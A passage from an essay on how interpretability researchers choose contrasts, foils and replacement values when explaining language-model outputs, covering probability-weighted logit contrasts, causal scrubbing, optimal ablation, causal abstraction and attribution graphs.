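Now take the gradient with respect to any activation in the network. The gradient of the last term is the sum of exp(z(j)) ∇z(j) over all tokens j, divided by the sum in brackets. But exp(z(j)) divided by that sum is just p(j), so

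∇log p(i) = ∇z(i) − Σⱼ p(j) ∇z(j) = Σⱼ p(j) [∇z(i) − ∇z(j)].

The second form holds because the probabilities sum to 1. Each bracket is the gradient of a logit difference with token j as the foil. Explaining a token's log-probability therefore contrasts it with every other token, weighted by that other token's probability.

In the Eiffel Tower example, component A adds 3, 3 and 0 to the logits of "Paris", "Rome" and "the", and component B adds 1, −1 and 0. Suppose the model also has a fixed term that favours common words, and that the final probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A's average contribution, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1, so its score for "Paris" is 3 − 2.1 = 0.9. B's average contribution is 0.5, so its score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. All of A's score comes from the contrast with "the", while B gets 0.3 from that contrast and 0.2 from the contrast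 with "Rome".

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), proposed nearly the same weighting for image classifiers. They take the explanation of one class's logit and subtract a weighted average of the explanations of all the other classes' logits. The weights are the other classes' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, "Rome" gets a weight of 0.25 and "the" gets 0.75, so A scores 2.25 and B scores 1.25. The ratio between the scores is the same as before. They prove that, for gradient methods, this weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the class's probability.

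The rescaled version is also exactly the gradient of the log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)]. It corresponds to the question "Why 'Paris' rather than not 'Paris'?", which Lipton thought amounted to asking for all the causes. Softmax makes that question more manageable because it turns "not 'Paris'" into a list of specific tokens, each with a weight.

Wang and Wang use the two-class case to argue for contrastive explanations. A classifier with two classes needs only one output number, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of one class. A feature's contribution to that number shows how far it favours one class over the other. If the classifier has two logits instead, the difference between the feature's contributions to them plays the same role. Explaining only one of the two logits therefore leaves out the comparison between classes that a single output includes automatically.

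For language models, training provides a further argument. Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the log-probability of the token that comes next in the training text. It follows the gradient derived above, which pushes down the logit of each wrong token in proportion to that token's probability, so this weighting helped shape the network.

The experimental support is weaker than it looks. Wang and Wang tested nine image classifiers by changing photographs very slightly in the direction that each explanation indicated. Changes based on the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the classifier's accuracy most. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, corrected an error in the published equations and found a similar pattern, while changes based on the single logit mainly raised that logit. This result was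 close to guaranteed, because a gradient points in the direction in which its own quantity rises fastest.

A second test used bird photographs in which the runner-up species had a probability above 0.1. Wang and Wang kept only the regions that an explanation counted in favour of the runner-up and measured the runner-up's share of the two leading species' combined probability, which was initially 29%. The share rose to 41% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 78% with the weighted version. Eriksson and colleagues got 46% and 76% respectively. The weighted contrast clearly finds what separates close competitors, though the test assumes that this is what an explanation should find. Wang and Wang leave the choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability to be decided "case by case".

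The main difficulty is that the weights change with each prompt, and the foil a researcher cares about may get very little weight. In the earlier three-token example with "is", "was" and "are", almost three quarters of the foil weight goes to "was", so the explanation is mostly about tense. In the sentences about Mary and John, "John" has only about 3% of the foil weight, so a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between the two names would be mainly about other tokens.

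One could reply that these weights reflect a fact about the network. If "John" was never a serious competitor, an explanation that concentrates on "John" exaggerates that name's importance. The weighted sum also keeps all the information, since anyone can split it into its separate contrasts. But if a researcher may split the sum and report only the part about "John", doing so does not misdescribe the network.

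The probabilities used as weights also change when a researcher intervenes. In the example, removing A completely raises the probability of "the" from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers the log-probability of "Paris" by 1.9. That is about twice A's score of 0.9, which is accurate only for small changes, such as weakening A by 1%. Probability weighting is a reasonable default when someone asks about an output without naming a foil, but it doesn't show that a named foil is wrong.

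### The runner-up token

A simpler rule uses only the second most probable token as the foil. If the program always picks the most probable token, the runner-up came closest to being the output.

But a tiny change in the probabilities can reverse the explanation. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.6, "Rome" has 0.21 and "the" has 0.19. The runner-up is "Rome", and B is the whole explanation. If "Rome" and "the" swap probabilities, the runner-up is "the", and A contributes three times as much as B. With probability weights, the same swap only moves A's score from 0.57 to 0.63 and B's from 0.61 to 0.59. The network has barely changed, so an explanation of how it works presumably shouldn't change much either.

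The runner-up rule also leaves out every token ranked below second, which matters more when the program samples tokens according to their probabilities. Wang and Wang show a photograph in which the bird's head is evidence for both the first-ranked species, the groove-billed ani, and the third-ranked one, the shiny cowbird. The weighted contrast shows that the head is stronger evidence for the cowbird. The runner-up contrast can't show this, because it compares the ani only with the second-ranked species. It also gives the top two species exactly opposite explanations, since each is the other's foil.

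Wang and Wang concentrate on the top two classes in most of their experiments because people usually want to know why a network didn't classify an apple pie as bread pudding, rather than why it didn't classify it as a Greek salad. This is a good reason, but it depends on people's interests, not the network. Even for them, the runner-up may be of little use in real failures, since Tan and colleagues often found that none of the model's top ten tokens would have corrected the output.

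Weighting all the other classes equally favours none of them, but when Wang and Wang do this with 200 bird species, the explanations of the other 199 largely cancel in the average. The contrastive explanation then looks almost the same as the explanation of the single logit. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the contrast under the equal, runner-up or probability-weighted rule, so testing for this doesn't determine which rule to use.

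### The training data

A rule for choosing foils doesn't determine which alternative activations to compare with. The network's training data are a natural source for these. During training, later components adapted to the values that earlier components took on those data, so those values are arguably the real alternatives.

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses data in this way to test hypotheses about a network. Suppose researchers think an attention head passes on only whether the subject is singular. If they are right, they should be able to replace its activation on "The key to the cabinets" with its activation on "The dog near the trees" and still get "is". If they think another head is irrelevant, they should be able to replace its activation with one from any input in the dataset. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the network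 at once, choosing at random among the inputs the hypothesis permits, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Redwood Research used the method to study *induction* in a small language model. In induction, a model predicts that a token will be followed by the same token that followed it earlier in the text. A simple hypothesis about the heads responsible preserved only 35% of the performance. Allowing information to flow through several more paths raised this to 86%.

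Some researchers replace a component's activation with its value on another input because, when they say that a component doesn't matter, they mean that its activation carries no relevant information about the particular input. A component can fail to matter in this sense even if replacing its activation with an enormous number would wreck the output. An activation from a random input has the usual properties of the component's values but no connection with the input in question. The contrast class is then all the values that the component takes on the dataset, weighted by how often each occurs.

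But the data aren't labelled to show which inputs belong to which task. For the induction study, the researchers used only web-text prompts ending in certain tokens after which induction is often more helpful than guessing from the last token alone. They chose these prompts to learn what determines when the model uses induction, as well as how it carries it out. A researcher interested only in how the model carries out induction could have used prompts on which it always works, and nothing in the web text rules out either choice.

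Using all the training data would avoid this choice. The alternatives to "The key to the cabinets" would then include recipes, football reports and computer code, and the explanation would include the components that make the model write an English verb at all. It would explain why the model gives this output rather than its usual range of outputs, which is a legitimate question but a different one from why the model writes "is" rather than "are". Researchers can restrict the data to ask the second question without misdescribing the network.

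Averaging over a large and varied contrast class can also hide a feature's effect. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour by comparing that hour with others in the data. They used *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. On average, temperature accounted for 47 rentals and the time of day for only 3. Yet the time of day had the largest effect of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so its effects largely cancelled out in the average.

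The data also contain accidental correlations. If every singular subject in a dataset were an object and every plural subject an animal, causal scrubbing couldn't distinguish a head that detects number from a head that detects animals. Redwood Research acknowledges this limit. Researchers can add prompts that separate the two features, but then they have partly chosen the contrast class themselves.

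### A neutral state

An activation of zero has no special meaning for most components, though it is the obvious candidate for a comparison value that carries no information. Using such a value would seem to avoid the choice of inputs. If a component's activation is always between 4 and 6, however, a 0 may affect later components like a very strong signal.

The mean is at least calculated from values that occur, but it may not be one of them. Suppose a component represents the day of the week with two numbers, as one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 around zero. If all days are equally common, the mean is the centre of the circle, (0, 0). The component never has this value, which is at distance 1 from all seven points. If some days are more common than others, the mean can move away from the centre, but an average of different points on a circle always lies inside it.

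Redwood Research objects to zeros and means partly for this reason, but whether an unfamiliar value does any harm depends on the later components. If they only measure how far the point lies in the direction of each day, the centre favours no day and is a good neutral value. If they respond to the point's angle, the centre is a problem because it has no angle and training did not cover such a case.

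Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a network's activations depend on each other so closely that replacing one nearly always creates a combination that never occurs, even if the new value comes from a real input. They therefore distinguish two ways a replacement can reduce performance. *Deletion* removes information that the network needs. *Spoofing* adds misleading information, so that the network treats the input like a different one or receives contradictory signals. If "Tuesday" replaces "Friday" in the example, the network loses the right day and gets a wrong one. Li and Janson want to measure only the drop in performance caused by deletion.

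Their method, *optimal ablation*, replaces a component's activation with whatever constant harms the model's performance least:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output when the component is set to a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over the task's inputs. Li and Janson find the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step, much as training adjusts weights.

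Suppose a component has the value 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 10 on the tenth, and a later neuron responds to anything above 0.5. Replacing the component's value with its mean, 1, would make the neuron respond to every prompt. Replacing it with 0 would make the neuron wrong on only one prompt in ten, so optimal ablation would use 0 or another value that doesn't activate the neuron.

The best constant, which optimal ablation uses, does no more harm on average than any other replacement that is independent of the input. This holds even for random replacements, because the harm from a random replacement is an average of the harms from constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. None of these replacements gives the network information about the input, so any extra harm that a zero, a mean or a random value does compared with the best constant must come from spoofing.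 For the typical component in the task with Mary and John, the loss under optimal ablation was about a third of the loss under mean ablation.

Optimal ablation provides the best argument for a neutral contrast, because it derives the replacement value from how the network responds. But the value also depends on the inputs. If the later neuron's signal were present on nine prompts out of ten, the best constant would be one that triggers it. The component's neutral state would then be "signal present" instead of "signal absent", even though the network had not changed. Li and Janson define a task as a set of inputs that people have put together to capture some aspect of the model's behaviour, so with optimal ablation people choose the set of inputs instead of the replacement value.

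Li and Janson give no completely precise definition of a component's importance and doubt that anyone can prove one measure of it to be the correct one. Some components always convey definite information, and for these no constant is an entirely neutral replacement. Testing a circuit with optimal ablation can also bring out mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task, although they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.

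One training method, *dropout*, does create a neutral value. It repeatedly sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and the network learns to work without them, so zero comes to mean that the component supplies no information. In such a network, replacing the activation with 5 would not show the effect of switching the component off. However, zero provides a fixed contrast only for components that were switched off this way in training, and only for questions about what would happen without them. Researchers also cannot obtain this contrast by retraining an existing model with dropout, since that would give them a different model. Li and Janson add that dropout encourages a network to spread the same work over many components, which makes its behaviour harder to trace to any of them.

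### Correct answers and normal behaviour

A network's task may set a standard of normal behaviour, much as the design of the smoking car does. If a network's only task is to identify dog breeds and it labels a beagle a foxhound, "beagle" is the obvious foil.

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) give a general account of why people make such comparisons. People's judgements about causes depend on which alternatives they consider relevant, and norms influence which alternatives those are. The norms can be statistical (what usually happens) or evaluative (what ought to happen). In one scenario, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later she has none when she needs to write down a message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, although the receptionist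 would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one. The alternative in which the professor follows the rule seems more relevant to them than the one in which the assistant gives up a pen for no reason.

This explains how people select causes, but the rule about pens doesn't change what either person contributed to the shortage. A norm can make one contrast more natural for people without making another false.

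Statistical and evaluative norms can also support different contrasts. Merrick and Taly describe a moving company whose model recommends hiring only men who are good at lifting. When the model recommends an applicant, how much of the recommendation is due to his sex and how much to his lifting ability depends on the people we compare him with.

| Compared with | Credit to being male | Credit to lifting |
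|---|---|---|
| a man who lifts badly | 0 | 1 |
| a woman who lifts well | 1 | 0 |
| a woman who lifts badly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a man who lifts well | 0 | 0 |

In the company's data, 40% of people are men who lift badly, 50% are men who lift well, 10% are women who lift badly, and none are women who lift well. Averaging over these people gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, so the model seems to rely mostly on lifting. If all four groups count equally, each feature gets 0.375. Comparison with a woman who lifts well shows the discrimination most clearly, but the statistical norm gives it no weight because the data contain no such woman. Someone who thinks sex should not affect hiring has a good reason to make that comparison.

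Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately. To explain why a program gave an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays. They also studied a rejected loan application. Credit score, income and existing debt seemed almost irrelevant when they compared the application with all applications, but all three counted for more when they compared it only with accepted ones. The rejected applicant presumably wants the second comparison, while a bank checking whether its model treats applications consistently might want the first.

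The task of a general-purpose language model is less clear. As a text predictor, the model works properly when it assigns high probability to what people would actually write next. If people often repeat a misconception, a good predictor will repeat it too. A user who wants the truth will see the same output as a failure and ask why the model didn't give the right answer. Tan and colleagues adopted a norm like the user's when they required the foil to return the output to a correct course.

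If the developers trained the model further to give true answers or to refuse certain requests, and this training clearly rewarded one kind of output over another, it is fair to say that the norm is part of the training. But suppose two companies use identical copies of a model, one to answer questions and the other to write alternative histories. Both copies write that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The first company will ask why the model wrote "Rome" rather than "Paris", while the second may ask why it wrote "Rome" rather than "Venice". The copies have the same weights and training, so the task can make one of these foils the right one only through what each company wants from the model.

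## The view that a full causal account needs no chosen contrast

The two companies whose models write "Rome" have different foils in mind, but both copies of the model produce the word through exactly the same steps. If an explanation described those steps completely, each company could look up whatever it wanted to know, and nobody would have to choose a foil beforehand. Some philosophers take a similar view of explanation in general. In mechanistic interpretability, the corresponding hope is that one correct causal model of a network could be used to answer every contrastive question about it.

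### Causal history

*Causal Explanation* (Lewis, 1986) holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. On this view, the whole explanation would be the whole truth about that history, which nobody ever has. For Lewis, asking a contrastive question is one way to indicate which part of the history one wants to hear about. He uses his own trip to Melbourne in 1979 as an example. Monash University's invitation is a good answer to why he went there rather than to Oxford. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains is a bad answer, because it would have been just as much a part of the history of a trip to Oxford. But it was still a cause of the trip to Melbourne, so it belongs in the whole explanation, whichever contrast the question draws.

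Temple went further in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), where he read "Why P rather than Q?" as "Why P and not Q?" On this reading, explaining P is enough if P rules out Q. For example, "is" and "are" cannot both come first, so we only need to explain why "is" came first.

Lipton replied that explaining a contrast can require less than explaining P, as in the paresis case. This can also be true when fact and foil exclude each other. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays may not explain why he saw *Jumpers* last night, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all, but it does explain why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*.

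Similarly, component B is enough to explain why "Paris" ranked above "Rome" in the Eiffel Tower example, but explaining why "Paris" ranked first also requires component A, which helps keep "Paris" above "the".

This is a good objection to Temple, because two questions with different answers can't have the same meaning. It is a weaker objection to Lewis, because someone who knew the whole history could answer both questions. The history of Lipton's evening includes the preference for contemporary plays, and the history of the output includes B.

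Lewis's account is harder to apply to comparisons between two cases. We can't learn from Jones's history whether Smith had syphilis. Likewise, a record of every activation on "The key to the cabinets" doesn't show which activations would differ on "The keys to the cabinets". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a full trace of the computation the *straightforward explanation* of an output.

We can get the missing activations by running the network on the second prompt. But the explanation then relies on what the network does with other inputs, not only on the history of one output. A single account that covers every contrast therefore requires a causal model of the network that predicts what would happen under many conditions.

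### One model for every contrast

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for each one that determines its value from the values of others. A neural network is already a causal model, with its activations as the variables, but it is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of the network.

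Their answer requires an *alignment*, which matches each variable in the simple model with a set of variables in the network and translates the values of one into values of the other. The alignment may leave some parts of the network unmatched. The simple model H is then a causal abstraction of the network L if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i),

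where τ translates states of the network and ω translates interventions. We can intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and run the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same place.

The usual intervention is the *interchange intervention*, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) identifies with activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a *base* input and replaces some of its activations with values from a run on a *source* input. Causal abstraction goes beyond ordinary patching because the researcher also makes the same swap in the simple model, which gives an exact prediction of what the network should do.

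Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third. The simple model has a variable S for the sum of the first two numbers, and its output is S plus the third. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives S = 3 and an output of 6, while the source input (4, 5, 0) gives S = 9 and an output of 9. Setting S to 9 in the base run gives 9 + 3 = 12, which neither input gives on its own. The researcher then replaces the value of the activation that supposedly holds S in the network's base run with its value from the source run, and checks whether the network outputs 12.

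An output of 12 supports the hypothesis. Other outputs help to show what the activation holds instead, though this source input is not the best one for the purpose:

| What the activation holds | Output with source (4, 5, 0) | Output with source (4, 6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| the sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 13 |
| the first number only | 9 | 9 |
| the second number only | 9 | 10 |
| the total of all three | 9 | 11 |
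| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

An output of 9 with (4, 5, 0) would leave three possibilities open, but using (4, 6, 1) separates them. One successful swap is also weak evidence, so the researcher should try many pairs of inputs.

If the network passes for every pair, the researcher can use the simple model to answer contrastive questions they hadn't thought of, without needing a new explanation for each one. For example, the network output 6 rather than 7 because S was 3 rather than 4, or because the third number was 3 rather than 4. Both answers are right, since either change would have given 7. The first answer applies if the counterfactual input is (1, 3, 3), and the second applies if it is (1, 2, 4).

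A full causal account improves on a collection of separate patching results. If two contrasts lead to different answers, both must follow from the same causal model, so it isn't enough to say that they answer different questions. A researcher's claim that the network computes S can also be wrong, whatever the purpose of the claim.

Simple models sometimes fit trained networks too. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a task in which a network is given two pairs of objects and must determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. By rotating the space of activations in a layer, which describes the same activations along different axes, researchers found this algorithm in a network that had learned the task. They had been unable to find it by matching its variables with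 groups of neurons.

### The ideal explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a trained network contains an ideal explanation, which they call its *ur-explanation*. It accounts for the network's behaviour on a distribution of inputs in terms of the structures the network has learned, and researchers' explanations are better or worse copies of it.

This gives them a stricter standard than reproducing the network's output. To be *explanatorily faithful*, an explanation must also imply activations close to the model's own at each layer, on inputs from a data distribution D. For example, one could explain a network that sums three numbers as adding the last two first. On (1, 2, 3), this explanation gives the right output, 6, but implies an intermediate value of 5 rather than 3. If the network computes S, the explanation is unfaithful even though it predicts every output correctly.

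The definition would be especially useful if there were only one ur-explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they argue that there is only one in an appendix, which adapts the *no miracles* argument for scientific realism. The original argument is that the success of scientific theories in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. The best theories are therefore probably approximately true, and the things they refer to, such as electrons, are probably real.

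They apply the argument twice. Neural networks also make accurate predictions about new data, which would be miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to structure in the world. So there are probably real representations in the network, and an ur-explanation built from them. If a researcher's explanation then predicts the activations at each layer very successfully, and interventions confirm that those activations work as representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation had little to do with the ur-explanation. So the researcher's explanation is probably approximately faithful.

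This is a reasonable case for thinking that a well-tested explanation describes something real in the network, but it doesn't show that only one explanation could pass the tests. Two theories can predict the same observations equally well, and then the success of both would be no miracle. The appendix asserts uniqueness in a closing sentence that doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

Suppose part of the adding network holds two values, the sum and the difference of the first two numbers. For (1, 2, 3) these are 3 and −1. One researcher describes this part as holding the sum and the difference, while another describes it as holding the first number and the second number in coded form. Each description determines the other, so both imply the same activations on every input. But they suggest different alternatives. Changing only the sum, from 3 to 9, turns the first two numbers into 4 and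 5. Changing only the first number, from 1 to 4, changes both the sum and the difference. We can't decide which of these changes to study from faithfulness alone.

Being shorter does not make an explanation more faithful. A full trace of the network's computation matches every activation exactly, so it would count as completely faithful.

### The inputs behind the definition

The distribution D in the definition of faithfulness differs slightly from a contrast class, though the two look alike. An explanation has to match the activations on each input in D separately, which doesn't require comparing inputs. The definition also has no foil.

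But D does limit which contrasts the explanation has to cover. If D contains only inputs whose third number is 3, then "add the first two numbers, then add 3" is a perfectly faithful account of the adding network. This account explains why (1, 2, 3) gives 6 rather than the 12 that (4, 5, 3) gives, but because it treats the third number as a constant, it can't explain why (1, 2, 3) gives 6 rather than the 3 that (1, 2, 0) gives.

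D also matters when the match is imperfect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues measure partial success by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. The researcher has to choose a probability distribution over the swaps. Suppose the activation that holds S works only when S is 9 or less, and another part of the network takes over for larger sums. A swap then succeeds only if S is 9 or less on both inputs. If all the test numbers are between 0 and 4, S never exceeds 8, and the accuracy is 100%. If the numbers are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, S is 9 or less for 55 of the 100 pairs of first and second numbers, and the accuracy drops to about 30% (0.55 × 0.55).

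Both tests use the same network and hypothesis, so the difference comes from the inputs. The source inputs are the alternatives with which the researcher compares the base, so the distribution in this test includes a contrast class.

A model that worked for every possible input would escape this problem, because 100% accuracy over all swaps means 100% accuracy over any selection of them. It would also cover any contrast between inputs. The argument for a contrast-free explanation is therefore strongest for small networks that compute something exactly. For a language model, a short description that holds for all possible text seems out of reach, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves set the goal as explaining a model's behaviour on some subset of the data, which someone has to choose.

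### Graphs from a single prompt

One method in current use seems to need no contrast. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced *attribution graphs* whose nodes are learned features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library that produces these graphs. The user supplies one prompt, without a counterfactual prompt or a dataset.

Researchers first train *transcoders*, which use a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time, to reproduce what the MLP layers add to the running sum. The library runs the model on the prompt and records the active features. It then freezes how much each attention head draws on each earlier position, along with the rescaling factors, at their values for this prompt. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which the library can calculate exactly. The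 graph also has *error nodes* for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Finally, the library prunes weak nodes and connections, and the user groups and labels the remaining features.

Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 (2B), a small language model, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph for its answer, "Austin", included a group of features for Texas, which suggests that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers did not need to compare Dallas with another city to find these features.

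The graph still involves comparisons, but they come from default settings. The library normally includes the ten most probable next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability, and calculates contributions to each token's logit. Hanna and colleagues do not specify whether each output node represents the raw logit or the logit minus the mean of all logits, a difference that affects what the graph explains.

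If it is a raw logit, the graph has the weakness that Srinivas and Fleuret found in gradient methods, since a shift in all the logits could change it. Subtracting the mean removes this problem, because the mean shifts by the same amount. But with V tokens in the vocabulary,

z(P) − mean = (1/V) Σⱼ [z(P) − z(j)],

so the node now stands for the average logit difference between the fact and every token in the vocabulary. The contrast class is the whole vocabulary, with equal weights.

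The Eiffel Tower example shows how much this can matter. Component A adds 3 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome", while component B adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "Rome". Neither component changes the logit of "the".

| Output node for "Paris" | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| raw logit | 3 | 1 |
| logit minus the mean of the three | 1 | 1 |
| logit minus the logit of "Rome" | 0 | 2 |

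A user can recover the last row from either of the others by subtracting the contributions to "Rome" from those to "Paris", since the mean cancels. The library also lets users request the difference between two logits directly. This supports the idea that one graph can serve many contrasts, at least among the tokens it includes. However, the subtraction is reliable only before pruning, which may keep a feature that strongly supports both cities and remove a weaker one that separates them.

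Features have an implicit alternative too. A feature's direct contribution is the amount that would be missing if the feature were zero and everything frozen stayed fixed. Zero is a more natural comparison for features than for ordinary components, because most features are inactive on most inputs. But the features come from transcoders that researchers designed and trained, and Hanna and colleagues note that a different design yields different types of features.

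Freezing attention leaves a larger gap. In the sentence about Mary and John, much of the explanation for "Mary" is that earlier heads make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". An attribution graph holds the name movers' attention fixed, so it would show what they copied but not why they attended to that name. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that these graphs often miss features relevant to attention, and they mention more recent work that tries to include them.

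The researchers also reintroduced a contrast when they tested the graph for "Austin". They used a second prompt, about Oakland, to find features for California. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin", originally the top answer, fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" came first with 30%. The test supports the idea that the features represent the state, but it directly shows only the effect of replacing Texas features with strongly boosted California features while reversing the Texas ones. Transcoder feature activations are never negative in normal operation, so no prompt could produce the values used for Texas.

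### Variables and precision

Researchers who look for one causal model also have to decide what its variables are. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it did so because the target was crimson, since this suggests that it would not have pecked at a scarlet one. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" gives the right comparison. Similarly, a model of why a network gives "is" after "The key to the cabinets" should probably have a variable for whether the subject is singular, not one for which noun it is, because replacing "key" with "lock" does not change the verb.

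Whether something counts as a cause can even depend on which variables are chosen. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. One internal variable records whether the first pair matches. The other computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the circuit outputs that answer. Changing only the first variable therefore does not change the output.

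No variable in the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but the second pair matches exactly when the two internal variables agree. So we can redescribe the circuit as having one variable for each pair. If we then change the first pair's variable and hold the second pair's fixed, both of the original variables change, and so does the output. Whether the match in the first pair makes a difference to the output therefore depends on what we hold fixed when we change it.

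Under the new description, the circuit fits the obvious algorithm perfectly, but many people would still deny that it really uses that algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard sympathise with this denial, but they point out that the redescription correctly predicts what would happen under each of its interventions. A recent proof shows that such fits become far too easy to find when there is no limit on redescription.

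Measuring precision also requires a choice. Suppose one simple model of the adding network is wrong by 0.1 on each of 1,000 inputs, and another is exactly right on 999 and wrong by 100 on the last. Both have an average error of 0.1. Someone who cares about the worst case will prefer the first, while someone who wants the rule that the network nearly always follows may prefer the second. The general definition of approximate abstraction leaves open how to measure the distance between two results and whether to take the average or the maximum of those distances.

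Researchers usually want to know what a network will do with untested inputs, and a description close to how the network works should predict this better than a contrived one. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this can make some of these choices less arbitrary. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which locating a network's causal variables helped to predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a network that has to decide whether a price lies between two numbers might get the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A set of variables that works only for dollars would fail to predict what the network does with lira, even if a researcher preferred that set. But this test depends on which new inputs belong to the task, and they note that people often have only a vague idea of where a task ends.

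## Whether changing the contrast changes the circuit

Experiments can't directly show what fixes the contrast for a network, but they can show how much the circuit depends on it. If every new contrast led to a different circuit, researchers could specify the network's circuit for a behaviour only relative to a contrast, which would support van Fraassen's view. If all reasonable contrasts led to the same circuit, the circuit would look like a fact about the network, consistent with the other two views. Such agreement would support the idea of a single causal model more than the idea that the network supplies the right contrast, because finding the right contrast matters little if they all give the same result.

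### Components, scores and algorithms

A circuit can change in its components, in its score, or in the algorithm that researchers attribute to it. Components are the easiest to compare, usually by their *overlap*, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. For example, a circuit of heads 1, 2 and 3 and a circuit of heads 2, 3 and 4 share two of four heads, so their overlap is 0.5. The score, such as faithfulness, can change while the components stay the same. The algorithm is what the components are supposed to do together, such as finding the names in a sentence and dropping the one that occurs twice.

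A circuit's components and its algorithm can change independently. When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, backup heads took over, so the components changed, but the model was presumably still copying the name that occurs only once. Conversely, the heads that detect the repeated name could have passed on either the name itself or its position, so the same list of heads was compatible with two algorithms.

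A change of algorithm would matter most to the dispute about contrasts, because two contrasts would then lead to different accounts of how the network works. A change of score matters least, because it may show only that one test is harder than another.

It also matters whether varying the contrast changes the question. To explain why a model gives "Paris" rather than "Rome", a researcher can take replacement values from the Colosseum prompt or average them over many landmarks, and the question stays roughly the same. Replacing "Rome" with "the" as the foil, or varying the relation instead of the landmark, produces a different question. All three views expect different questions to have different answers, so finding a new circuit for a new question gives little reason to prefer one of them. A new circuit for the same question is harder to explain for anyone who thinks the network has one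 correct circuit. The distinction between the same question and a new one isn't perfectly sharp, since on Schaffer's account every replacement value is a different alternative cause.

### One question, several replacement values

In 2024, Zhang and Nanda found that counterfactual runs made by adding noise to a prompt could point to different parts of a model than runs made by replacing some of the prompt's tokens. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found in the same year that faithfulness scores can depend on how researchers replace the activations outside a circuit.

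More recent results are mixed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models with roughly three to four billion parameters on six tasks, including two-digit addition, logical expressions and sentences like the one about Mary and John. They paired each of 1,000 prompts per task with a counterfactual prompt and used EAP-IG to estimate every component's effect for each prompt. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

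To test a circuit, Li and Subramani set its activations to zero and compared the resulting loss in accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random components of the same types. On average, the loss from removing the circuit was larger by 56% of the model's normal accuracy. When they replaced the activations with their averages over the task's counterfactual prompts instead of zeros, the difference was 59%. The losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 across all combinations of models, circuits and tasks.

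Circuits made of individual neurons were a little more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was 0.80 with *relevance patching*, another fast method for estimating effects. In the two Llama models, accuracy fell by almost half when the neuron circuits found with this method were set to zero, but by 36% and 39% when they were set to averages.

However, Li and Subramani tested the same circuits both times without repeating the search. Their rerun shows that the score hardly depends on the replacement value in most of these cases, but it can't show whether searching with a different value would have found the same components. The result fits all three views, since even van Fraassen's doesn't require every choice to make a difference.

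In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tried more replacement values on a more artificial task. They gave Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 attention heads, prompts that contain 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful". Neither answer is correct, but increasing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changes the model's preference between the two words. The researchers looked for a set of at most 12 heads that accounts for this change.

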